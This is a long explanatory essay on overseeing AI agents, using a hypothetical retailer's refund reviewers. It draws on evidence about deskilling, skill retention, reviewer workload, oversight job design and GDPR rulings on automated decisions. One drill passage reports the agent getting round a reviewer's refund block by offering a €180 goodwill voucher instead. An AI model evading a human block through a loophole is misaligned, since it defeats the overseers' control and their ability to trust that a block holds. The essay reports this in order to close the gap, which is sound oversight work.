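The engineers rerun the old set of 120 cases. The agent still escalates every theft it escalated before, but it now also escalates two routine requests from honest customers who had recently changed their email address. The manager accepts these two extra escalations. A reviewer who hasn't seen the wording of the rule writes 20 new theft cases, and the agent escalates 19. In the case it missed, a staff member had changed the email address by phone and recorded the change in a system the agent couldn't read. The engineers give the agent access to that record and run both sets again.

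Next, in a drill, a reviewer refuses a test request for store credit. The refund stays blocked, but the agent offers the customer a €180 goodwill voucher because the block applies only to refunds. The engineers extend the block to vouchers before the rule goes live.

The reviewers spend fifteen minutes deciding three example cases, including one from an honest customer, and discuss why the rule exists. Over the following weeks, the planted errors include thefts of store credit.

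A month later, the retailer rechecks 300 randomly chosen store-credit refunds that the agent issued on its own and finds one theft. The thief had waited nine days after changing the email address. The retailer adds the case to its edge-case set, and the manager has to decide whether to extend the rule to 14 days or wait for more evidence.

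## Keeping the skill to judge without the AI

Planted errors show what reviewers catch with their usual tools. Suppose the retailer gives its team a fraud checker, a program that compares photos, account changes and past claims to flag requests that look dishonest. The team catches more thieves than before. Then the checker goes offline, and the reviewers have to spot thieves without it.

Overseers need what Gan and Gan call verification capacity, the ability to detect a specified kind of error without the automated check they usually rely on. The kind of error has to be specified because a reviewer may still recognise a repeated claim long after losing the ability to spot an altered photo.

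### Telling lost skill from lost attention

If Ruiz approves a thief's claim that morning, the mistake alone doesn't show whether Ruiz lost track of the case, deferred to the agent or no longer has the skill to judge the claim.

The retailer can find out why Ruiz misses altered photos by giving Ruiz similar claims under different conditions. If the misses stop once Ruiz has time to read the whole file, Ruiz was losing track. If they stop when the screen hides the recommendation, Ruiz was deferring to the AI. If Ruiz still misses altered photos with the full file, plenty of time and no recommendation, Ruiz lacks the skill and needs practice or training.

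Even then, the retailer can't tell whether Ruiz lost the skill or never had it, unless it tested the team before introducing the checker.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known study that measured skill before AI was introduced comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. From then on, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether the doctor used the AI.

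In the three months before they had the AI, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after they got it, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they performed with the AI off. That is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and there was still a fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

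Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation, although the paper's title refers to deskilling. The doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience and were still doing almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, and three months is a short time in which to lose a skill.

Something else about the period may have lowered detection. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The study had no data on how long doctors spent looking. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of colonoscopies, no better than before the AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the doctors were less attentive but may not have lost any skill.

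Later studies found no clear decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The 95% confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate loss of skill.

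Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after the AI had been removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so the effect may be temporary. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) found no decline at a Japanese centre where half of the examination rooms had AI for three years. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas even improved in the rooms without AI. However, the ordinary experience doctors gained over those three years could have hidden a loss of skill.

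In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes that evidence of this kind doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. Budzyń and two co-authors called their study "hypothesis-generating" when they answered letters about it.

In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who leave part of a task to a reliable tool may just be moving their attention to other parts. This becomes unsafe when a hospital doesn't preserve the abilities it would need if the tool failed or misled doctors. They recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling practice with the AI off. Separate audits make sense even if the Polish result is wrong, since a hospital that only measures performance with AI would never notice a decline in performance without it.

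### The skills that pilots keep

Some skills seem to last much longer than others. In *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) found that the ability to scan instruments and control the aircraft holds up reasonably well in pilots who use automation. They tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with three levels of automation, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

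The pilots' thinking skills, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, held up less well (Werfelman, 2015, *Use It or Lose It*). According to a summary from NASA, where Casner worked, people retain hand-eye skills once they have learned them well, but recalling procedures and reasoning through steps need regular practice.

Other research is less reassuring about manual flying skills. Gan and Gan cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann, who had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach manually. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience did. This doesn't prove that practice made the difference, because pilots who often fly by hand may have been better at it to begin with.

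A refund reviewer's job is nearly all thinking. Ruiz will probably remember how to freeze an account, but noticing that a new email address, a new card and a courier's photo together point to theft is more like navigating without a map. Casner and colleagues also found that keeping such skills may depend on how actively pilots supervise the automation. This suggests that a reviewer who makes real decisions every day may keep more skill than one who just clicks Approve.

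### Why a better checker can leave a weaker team

Skill can also fade because an organisation decides not to pay for it. In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation that relies on an automated checker makes this choice even though it foresees the loss of skill and bears the full cost of every missed error.

The model measures detection with the sensitivity index *d′*, and evidence from separate sources adds up:

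*d′*² = baseline + skill + checker

The baseline is what people notice without special training, and it stays at 0.25. Skill is what training and practice add. When the checker fails, its contribution drops to zero.

Extra evidence helps less when there is already plenty. Suppose a team has a skill of 0.48, its checker contributes 16, and the team wrongly stops 5% of good cases. One more unit of skill would raise the team's detection rate from 99.3% to 99.5% while the checker works, but from 21.5% to 37.1% when the checker is down. Since the checker works most of the time, the organisation gets little for the money it spends on practice and stops paying for it.

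The table shows where three organisations end up after the checker has worked for a long time. The figures are simulated and assume that staff lose 15% of their skill each period.

| Checker's contribution | Routine work kept for practice | Skill | Detection while the checker works | Detection when it first fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| 6.25 | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% |
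| 16 | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% |

The organisation with the best checker still does best overall. In a long simulation where the checkers sometimes fail, it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the worst checker. It does worse only during failures, when it misses 41.3% of errors, compared with 23.0%.

That may be a good trade-off for a retailer whose errors arrive at a steady rate, but it is a bad one if thieves find out that the checker is down and all strike that morning. The trade-off also gets worse when someone else bears the damage. In the model, an organisation that has the middle checker and bears only 30% of the damage detects 23% of errors at the first failure, instead of 50%. A retailer that leaves customers to cover the losses from stolen accounts has the same incentive.

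The result depends on the checker being a substitute for skill. Some tools need an expert to interpret them, and improving such a tool could make skill more valuable. In Gan and Gan's model, this can also happen when the limit on false alarms is very strict and detection is low.

An organisation can instead set a minimum detection rate that it must meet even when the checker is down. In the illustration, a 50% minimum adds no cost with the two weaker checkers, because the organisations using them already meet it. With the best checker, the minimum adds about 15% to the combined cost of errors, practice and training.

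### How much skill to hold in reserve

If the retailer retrains its reviewers only after the checker fails, they will have to rely on the skill they have left, which will keep fading until the training takes effect.

Suppose reviewers lose 10% of their skill each month and new training first helps four months after the failure. The team must then get through the day of the failure and the next three months on its existing skill, 90% of which survives each month. To have a skill of 1 left after three months, it needs to start with

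1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

If a share *q* of skill survives each period and new training takes effect after *L* periods, the team must start with 1/*q*^(*L* − 1) times the required skill level.

The table applies this rule to a team that must catch 90% of thefts without the checker while wrongly refusing 5% of honest requests. The catch rates come from the model's formula, with its baseline of 0.25.

| Time since the failure | Skill without a reserve | Thefts caught | Skill with a reserve | Thefts caught |
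|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 90% | 1.372 | 96% |
| 1 month | 0.900 | 87% | 1.235 | 94% |
| 2 months | 0.810 | 84% | 1.111 | 92% |
| 3 months | 0.729 | 81% | 1.000 | 90% |

The team therefore needs to start with 37% more skill than the minimum, which means catching 96% of thefts instead of 90%. It needs less if trainees are due to qualify during those months, or if reviewers regain skill by working without the checker. They seem likely to regain at least some, so the rule is cautious.

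The 10% figure is only an example. To find its own, the retailer would have to test reviewers without the checker, record how much they practise and test them again later. One month's loss is too small to detect in a test with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases, so the retailer should pool the whole team's results or leave longer between tests.

### Rules that make people practise

Nuclear and aviation regulators set some requirements for keeping skills current. Gan and Gan describe the US rules as of September 2026. To keep an active licence, a reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before resuming. Every licence holder must also pass an operating test each year and practise handling specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

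Airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. These are easy to count, but they don't show how much a pilot flew by hand in between.

In January 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to include manual flight in ordinary operations and training, citing an increase in manual handling errors. Three years later, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots who use and monitor automation stay proficient at manual flying. The FAA was also poorly placed to find out how often pilots flew manually. It has issued several alerts and circulars on manual skills, according to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, but such advice doesn't measure how much pilots practise.

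Practice also has to cover the situations in which people will have to take over. In 2009, the automation on Air France flight 447 handed control to the crew after an airspeed sensor gave faulty readings, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* quotes the accident report, which listed among the contributing causes the lack of any training in manual handling at high altitude, training that three landings a quarter would not have provided.

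Gan and Gan suggest that organisations could borrow the structure of the reactor rules, with a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test and a supervised return to work for anyone who falls short. At the retailer, each reviewer could judge 30 cases a month with the checker's flags hidden. The checker would still run and would show its result after the reviewer had decided but before any money moved, so the customer would lose no protection and the reviewer would get feedback. If a case takes ten minutes this way instead of just under seven, the practice adds about 100 minutes of work per reviewer each month, which costs the retailer about €100 at its usual €60 an hour.

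A hospital can't copy this as easily, because repeating a colonoscopy with the AI on would put the patient through it twice. This may be why van de Sande and colleagues include simulation among their forms of practice.

Mitchell and colleagues also want overseers to do the underlying task regularly without AI, but they give no amount, and nobody seems to know how much is enough. The Polish doctors did almost half of their work unaided and still found fewer adenomas, so the retailer shouldn't treat 30 cases a month as proof that its staff have kept the skill. It also needs the regular test, using the kinds of theft that the checker normally catches.

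### Where the next reviewers come from

Ruiz learned to recognise a suspicious claim by handling thousands of ordinary ones. The agent handles those now, so a new recruit sees mostly difficult cases and has little sense of what a normal one looks like. Practice rules can preserve Ruiz's skill but can't give it to the recruit. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who use agents for unfamiliar tasks may never develop the skills they need to take over. The article *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* raises the same concern about early-career physicians.

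The results for the seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial are consistent with this worry but don't prove it. These doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of colonoscopies before they had AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. After adjustment for differences between patients, almost none of the gain remained once the AI was off, so the doctors don't seem to have learned much from using it. However, three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could easily have missed a modest improvement.

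How people use AI may matter as much as whether they use it. Gan and Gan cite a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which AI assistance affected how well people learned a programming library, and the effect depended on how they worked with the AI. The experiment was about learning something new, so it can't show how fast an experienced reviewer's skill fades.

An organisation can also run short of senior people while it has plenty of juniors. ICLR, a large AI research conference, received about 60% more papers in 2025 than in 2024. Its list of reviewers more than doubled that year, when it first required authors to review. But the number of area chairs, who weigh up conflicting reviews and help reach decisions, grew by only 32%, so the average load rose from 11.6 to 14.1 papers per chair. These counts don't show that decisions got worse, but they do show that an organisation can recruit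 people to check work much faster than it finds people to settle disagreements.

The retailer can work out how many trainees it needs. If reviewers stay four years on average, a team of four loses one a year. If a new reviewer takes 18 months to train, the retailer needs one or two people in training at all times. A manager who looks only at today's caseload will see the trainees as surplus staff.

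In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026) try to account for such losses when deciding whether to automate a role. Part of their method scores how much unwritten knowledge an organisation would lose by automating it. The score is weighted 40% on how hard the knowledge is to write down, 30% on how irreversible the loss would be, and 30% on how critical the role is. A role that scores 0.70 or more stays human. The weights come from discussions inside Santander AI Lab, and the worked examples use stylised roles, so the numbers are a starting point at best.

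The score also doesn't reflect a job's value as training. An ordinary refund clerk's job would probably score low because it requires little knowledge that can't be written down, even though future reviewers learn their trade in it. The method partly compensates with a warning when automated tasks take up at least 80% of the working time in a process. But the warning disappears if regulations require a person at any one step, even if that person only provides a signature, which wouldn't train anybody.

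Simulation is an alternative to keeping the junior job. Gan and Gan note that simulation with deliberate practice has outperformed traditional clinical training for specific skills. The retailer has records of thousands of refunds with known outcomes, so a trainee could decide 50 a day, mostly ordinary ones, and learn immediately which were thefts. Trainees can't learn to question a caller from past records, so they should also take some live cases alongside Ruiz.

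### When a backup costs less than practice

Practice and trainees cost money, and the retailer may have cheaper ways to survive a failure. It could hold refunds until the checker returns, run a second checker or bring in outside experts. Gan and Gan accept this objection. If other protection is good enough and arrives in time, the reserve of human skill can be small or even zero.

The objection is right for a short failure. At 36 cases an hour, holding every escalated refund for four hours would delay 144 customers, most of whom would barely notice. Holding them for a month would delay more than 5,000. Some work can't be paused even briefly, such as flying an aircraft.

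A second checker helps only if it doesn't fail at the same time or in the same way as the first. Two programs trained on the same past claims, for example, may both miss a new kind of altered photo.

The team could also become more suspicious while the checker is down. In the simulation, the organisation with the best checker raises its detection rate from 21.5% to 50.6% by accepting false alarms on 20% of good cases instead of 5%. The retailer would wrongly flag four times as many honest customers, but it could apologise to them later, and the team would need no extra training.

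All of these measures start when somebody knows that the checker has failed. People will notice if it goes offline, but they may not notice if it keeps running and misses a new kind of fraud. Fresh test cases can reveal those misses, but somebody has to work out the right answers without relying on the checker.

If the retailer can hold refunds safely, it can keep as few as two of its four reviewers in full practice. It needs two because two people should label each test case independently. Keeping both in practice costs €200 a month, less than two stolen refunds of €150 each.

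## Designing the overseer's job

Ruiz could keep every skill the retailer needs and still come to hate the work. A reviewer who spends 40 hours a week on refunds may stop caring about the answers, or resign and take years of experience with them. The retailer therefore has to design the reviewer's whole week as well as how each case is handled.

### Why some supervisory jobs are better than others

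Supervising automated systems can be a very good job. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), an MIT report on more than twenty companies that were trying out generative AI, compares two groups of operators. Operators of complex nuclear and aerospace systems have work that is widely regarded as interesting and well paid, if intense. Operators who watch automated machines in factories often earn less, and their jobs are harder to fill.

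Control room operators combine incomplete information from many sources, coordinate with other organisations such as fire services, and decide what to do when no procedure fits. Those in power networks and remote mining centres also try to anticipate problems. A machine operator who mostly waits for a jam and then restarts the line uses far less judgement.

Armstrong and Shah see the same range emerging around generative AI. Some tools leave people with the tedious review of what the AI has written, while others require people to interpret information and troubleshoot. One insurer in the study planned to have AI summarise the manuals and data that its field agents used to search themselves. The job gets worse if agents only check the summaries for mistakes, but it may improve if they use the time saved to examine properties more closely.

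The report relies mainly on interviews and meetings with large, established companies, and it doesn't measure how much overseers earn or how they feel about their work. Pay in nuclear power also reflects long training and how serious a mistake can be, so making refund reviews more interesting won't necessarily raise wages. But the companies used similar technology in very different ways, which suggests employers have a choice about the jobs they create.

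### Five features of good oversight work

In 2025, Faas and colleagues proposed that good oversight work is stimulating, autonomous, relational and tolerable, and allows mastery. They began with four workshops for 12 people who had graded work in computer science or psychology. Each group of three had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

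Most participants started by regrading everything themselves, then decided this was inefficient. Some felt bored or useless. One participant had a better time looking for students the AI had failed unfairly. In a second session, the groups made paper models of the screen they would have liked to use.

Participants wanted a clear role, some insight into the AI's decisions, a meaningful contribution, and contact with colleagues and the AI. Faas and colleagues matched these wishes to SMART, an existing model that brings together decades of research on what makes work satisfying. They came up with twelve points for designers to consider, grouped under the model's five features.

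| Feature | What the overseer needs | Idea from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Varied skills and a purpose | A separate area for borderline cases, so that no student fails unfairly |
| Allowing mastery | An understanding of the AI and of the role, and feedback on results | Figures showing how a correction changed the marks |
| Autonomous | Some choice about when and how to check | Tools for sorting answers and saving some for later |
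| Relational | Contact with colleagues and with the people affected | A "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers |
| Tolerable | A manageable load and a clear division of work with the AI | No "accept" button for each mark, because it tempted people to regrade everything |

These features can conflict. Some participants wanted a human-like AI to talk to, which might make the work less lonely but also make people trust the AI too much. More freedom can also leave people less sure what their role is. The workshops didn't test whether any of these ideas help people catch more errors, and nobody did the oversight task for longer than 20 minutes.

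### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

In a study published in 2026, Faas and colleagues followed a real oversight job for three months. Eight tutors on a university statistics course taught tutorials and graded exercises. They also oversaw an AI learning assistant that 159 students used to work through problems. Each tutor had to review at least five anonymised conversations a week and write feedback on how the assistant should have behaved.

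A researcher sat in on the tutors' twelve weekly meetings, and the tutors filled in four questionnaires and took part in workshops after six and twelve weeks. They had plenty of freedom and could manage the workload, but they found the task repetitive. One complained that it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students. The tutors mentioned the oversight work less and less in their meetings as the course went on.

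In week nine, the researchers introduced six changes.

| Change | What it offered tutors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | A choice of conversations, for example by length | Tutors valued the control and could pick more stimulating cases |
| Peer sharing | A page for discussing conversations with other tutors | It created a sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Comments on the feedback they had written | Useful, but tutors wanted comments more often |
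| Save for later | A way to set conversations aside | Tutors said little about it, though one saved cases to discuss with colleagues |
| Student messaging | A way to write to the student concerned | It allowed more targeted help, but students were anonymous and couldn't reply |
| New instructions for the assistant | A chance to see their feedback change its behaviour | Tutors welcomed it, but it happened only once |

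The questionnaire results were also mixed. Ratings for mastery rose for seven tutors and stayed the same for the eighth. Tutors praised peer sharing, but all but one rated the task as only as relational as before, or less so. The researchers suggest that a little contact may have made tutors notice how much was missing. Ratings for tolerability also fell somewhat, perhaps because the tutors' own studies were getting busier.

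After all six changes, the tutors' main complaint was still that they couldn't tell whether their feedback made any difference. For most of the course it didn't, so a better interface could not have shown them any effects. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before letting it affect students, so the researchers used it to revise the assistant only once.

Tutors were also unsure what the assistant was supposed to do. One noticed that they had criticised something in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can show people where they disagree, but somebody still has to decide what counts as good behaviour and take responsibility for that decision.

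Eight tutors are too few to show how common these problems are. In the second workshop, all eight said that the impact of their work was unclear. A random sample of eight overseers would give the same result about 5% of the time even if only 69% of all overseers felt this way (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). The tutors also weren't a random sample, since they worked on one course with one assistant and talked to each other every week.

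The evidence for the changes is weaker still. All six changes began at the same time, tutors used them for only about three weeks, and there was no comparison group. The study didn't measure whether tutors got better at spotting the assistant's mistakes. It does show that capable people with a light workload can lose interest in oversight, and it gives a believable reason for this.

The retailer can check for the same problem by asking each reviewer to name a recent decision and say what happened afterwards. If Ruiz never hears what the fraud specialist found after the account was frozen, the retailer should start sending reviewers the results.

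### Letting overseers write the rules

The retailer could make reviewers' effect more visible by letting them set escalation thresholds, write edge cases and revise the escalation pathway. Ruiz's suggestion that a thief might ask for store credit probably did more good than a day of approvals, because it led the retailer to find 12 thefts and change a rule.

Writing rules also takes more skill than applying them. To write a useful edge case, a reviewer must work out what a thief would try and which facts would reveal the theft. To propose a threshold, they must consider what errors and reviews cost. Writing rules also adds variety to the week, and discussing the proposals can give the team the shared standard that the tutors lacked.

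Faas and colleagues also expect setting limits in advance to be more varied work than monitoring, but they note that nobody has studied this kind of oversight empirically. They warn that its effects on the people concerned may still be hard to see. Ruiz's rule might prevent ten thefts without Ruiz learning which customers it protected, so the retailer would have to report the results.

The work is time-consuming. If a case takes 20 minutes to write and two other people each spend 15 minutes labelling it, twelve cases take ten hours of staff time. At nine reviews an hour, the team could have judged 90 real cases instead.

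Reviewers also have a personal interest in the threshold because it determines their workload. They may want fewer cases escalated if they are exhausted, or more if they fear redundancies. Reviewers who write their own tests may make them too easy. Even honest reviewers won't think to test for problems they have never noticed, such as altered photos.

These objections are good reasons not to give reviewers the final say, but reviewers can take a large part in the work by proposing thresholds, writing edge cases and redesigning the escalation message. The manager should still approve any change, and someone outside the team should still plant the errors. When the retailer rejects a proposal, it should tell reviewers why, or they will be as unsure of their influence as the tutors were.

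### Casework, rotation and breaks

The eight tutors provide some direct evidence about combining AI oversight with other work. One said that reading the assistant's conversations helped them reflect on their own teaching, and seeing students in tutorials may have made up for the lack of contact in the oversight task. But nobody compared the tutors with full-time overseers.

Casework could also protect a reviewer's independence. Several tutors valued what they learned from the oversight task, including how the assistant answered, but Faas and colleagues warn that learning from a system can make people's judgement depend on it. A reviewer who handles some complaints from start to finish without the agent has another way to learn what a good decision looks like. The reviewer shouldn't do casework and oversight at the same time, though, since people in the 1993 flight simulation missed more failures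 when they had other tasks at the same time.

Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating overseers between different tasks, or between versions of a task with and without AI. They don't test this, and the only evidence for it comes from other work. The 1996 experiment in which people briefly took back a task from automation gives some support to the second idea.

Changing rooms doesn't seem to be enough to keep people accurate during a long task. In *Face matching in a long task* (Alenezi, Bindemann and colleagues, 2015), students decided 1,000 times whether two photographs showed the same person. Their accuracy fell during the task, even when they moved to a different room after every 200 pairs.

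Five-minute breaks didn't prevent the decline either. At first, students spotted just over 80% of the pairs that showed different people. By the end, they spotted only about half, even though they rested one minute for every two they worked. A group without these breaks did no worse. This is discouraging for passport control, where the officer has to notice that a traveller is using someone else's passport.

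In Europe, airport security officers may screen X-ray images for only 20 minutes before they take a break or change tasks. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) compared 22 officers at one airport who could screen for up to an hour with 19 who kept to the usual limit. Over about four months, the first group's detection of fake threats stayed stable when the workload was low or average. When it was high, those officers worked faster as the session went on and missed more of the fake threats.

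Buser and colleagues suggest considering a limit of 30 or 40 minutes. But officers in the longer sessions could stop whenever they felt tired, and they stopped after 35 minutes on average. The results therefore don't show what would happen if an employer made everyone work for an hour.

Air traffic controllers work for longer periods. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, a review, recommends a break after every two hours of continuous work. It reports that attention improves only for about the first half hour after a break, and finds no agreement on the best timing for breaks.

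None of these studies involved people overseeing AI agents, so the retailer can't copy a time limit from them. The airport results suggest that limiting reviewers to nine cases an hour may matter more than the exact length of a session. Breaks are worth having even if they don't improve accuracy. In an earlier experiment that Buser and colleagues describe, officers who screened for an hour without a break reported more distress than those who took breaks.

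### Pairs, loyalties and targets

A second reviewer can add less protection than expected, because people may check less carefully when they know somebody else is checking too, which psychologists call social loafing. If two reviewers each catch 80% of errors and work independently, together they catch 96%. If each reviewer's catch rate falls to 55%, the pair catches about 80%, the same as one careful reviewer, but with twice the labor.

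Studies of people monitoring other kinds of automation provide evidence of this. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, two aviation studies found that pairs detected no more autopilot failures than individuals did. In other studies, which used a chemical plant task, people checked automated decisions less often when they worked in pairs. In one of these studies, the pair's combined checking was not significantly greater than that of a person working alone.

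The retailer should therefore use two reviewers only for decisions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as disclosing an address. Each should record a decision before seeing the other's. The retailer should also measure whether the pair catches more planted errors than a single reviewer, because working separately may not stop people from relying on each other.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that overseers should not benefit from approving the AI's output. They don't test this in AI oversight, but the reasoning is sound. A salesperson who earns commission on an order has a reason not to check too closely whether the agent should have accepted it. At the retailer, reviewers shouldn't report to a manager whose bonus depends on how many refunds the agent handles without help.

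Complete separation isn't always practical. A programmer who wants a coding agent to finish may also understand the code best. In that case, the programmer can review most of the work while a colleague with no stake in the deadline approves the riskiest changes.

Targets can also distort reviews. The reviewers in the earlier example catch 90% of errors at nine cases an hour but only 70% at 12. If one case in ten contains an error, they stop 8.1 errors in ten hours at the slower speed and 8.4 at the faster one. Under a target based on cases per hour, the faster speed would count as a 33% improvement, although the reviewers stop only about 4% more errors and miss four times as many.

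Mitchell and colleagues propose removing targets that reward volume and rewarding good oversight instead. Laboratory research shows that rewards can affect attention. In *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, the prospect of a large loss most reliably reduced the usual decline in attention, especially among people who had already practised the task. But the experiments don't show what happens over months of work, or whether people facing a penalty would protect themselves by refusing good cases.

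The retailer has no tested bonus scheme for AI oversight to adopt. It can avoid the most obvious mistake by not setting individual speed targets, and judge the team on how many planted errors it catches and how many valid refunds it refuses. Armstrong and Shah suggest random extra checks, like those in airport security, to make people who use AI more accountable for errors. These checks are less likely to encourage rushing than a target for cases per hour.

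### A week for six overseers

Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and escalates 3% of them. Four reviewers who each judge nine cases an hour can handle the resulting 30 cases and are busy 83% of the time. The average wait is about seven minutes, using the earlier queueing formula.

The retailer employs six reviewers so that four can always be on the queue. Everyone works from 8:30 to 17:00 with an unpaid half-hour lunch, and the queue is open from 9:00. The reviewers work in three pairs that take turns away from the queue, so each person spends no more than two hours on it before an hour of something else. The members of a pair share only a timetable, and each reviewer judges cases alone.

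The table shows the team's combined hours.

| Work | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing escalated cases | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 160 |
| Paid breaks | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Handling complaints without the agent | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 24 |
| Team meetings | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Rechecking refunds the agent paid alone | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Writing and labelling edge cases | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
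| Practice without the fraud checker | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Testing rule changes and running drills | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Spare time for difficult cases | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 240 |

Both meetings take place before the queue opens. On Monday, the reviewers learn what happened after their recent decisions and which planted errors they missed. On Thursday, they discuss cases they disagreed about and propose changes to the rules. The manager answers the previous week's proposals at that meeting.

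On Tuesday, some reviewers write twelve edge cases, and on Wednesday, two other reviewers independently label each one. The eight hours of rechecks cover 72 refunds a week, or nearly 300 every four weeks. Each reviewer gets seven practice cases a week, or about 30 a month.

A fraud specialist outside the team plants the test cases. If these make up 3% of the 1,200 cases in the weekly queue, the specialist has to prepare 36. At ten minutes each, that adds six hours the table doesn't include.

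Five people could cover the queue and take the same breaks, with 27.5 hours left for everything else. The sixth person costs €2,400 a week at the retailer's usual €60 an hour. But the team spends 24 hours a week on complaints that other staff would otherwise handle, so the net cost of the better job is less than that.

If one reviewer is ill, the team loses 40 hours but still has to cover the queue. It can drop the complaints work and spare time, which frees 30 hours, and do about half of the edge-case work. It should keep the rechecks, because without them nobody would know whether the agent had got worse that week. If two reviewers are ill, the other four would have to spend all their paid time on the queue, without breaks, so the retailer should slow the agent down.

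## Authority, accountability and the legal meaning of a human decision

If two reviewers are ill and the manager keeps the agent at full speed, the other four will start approving cases they haven't read. Each approval will still carry a reviewer's name, and the retailer may call it a human decision. Whether that is true can matter in law, because several sets of rules treat a decision differently when a person has taken a real part in it.

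### When a signature is not enough

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

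A €40 refund is probably too small to qualify. But suppose the retailer also lets sole traders sell through its website, and its agent suspends traders for suspected fraud. A suspended trader loses income, so the retailer must either meet one of the three exceptions or have a person really make the decision.

Having an employee click Approve isn't enough to make an automated decision a human one. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) cites guidelines in which EU data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review".

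In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on the score. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions, but the German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". If only the lender's refusal had counted as the decision, SCHUFA could have escaped the rules on automated decisions, and the lender couldn't have explained the score because lenders generally don't know how the agency calculates it.

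The Court of Justice of the EU did not settle how much a bank employee would have to do for a loan refusal to count as a human decision. Reviewers who almost always agree with a system may still be careful, so an organisation needs evidence other than the agreement rate that they are making the decisions.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that software flagged suspected fraud and two employees then made the decision. Uber's internal rules required them to examine facts beyond the software's output. The court found that the decisions about three of the drivers were solely automated, because Uber hadn't explained how the employees influenced them and nothing showed that anyone had contacted the drivers. The fourth driver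 had been interviewed before losing the account, which made human intervention plausible.

Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that the court considered Uber's reviews purely symbolic. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that there were no examples or figures of employees talking to a blocked driver before making the final decision, although its summary of the outcome contradicts the other two accounts. An interview shows only that somebody listened, not that the driver's answers could have changed the result, but it is better evidence than Uber's two reviewers and written procedure, which many internal audits would probably have accepted.

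The Dutch data protection authority has also fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Complaints from 171 French drivers led to the investigation. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed the fine.

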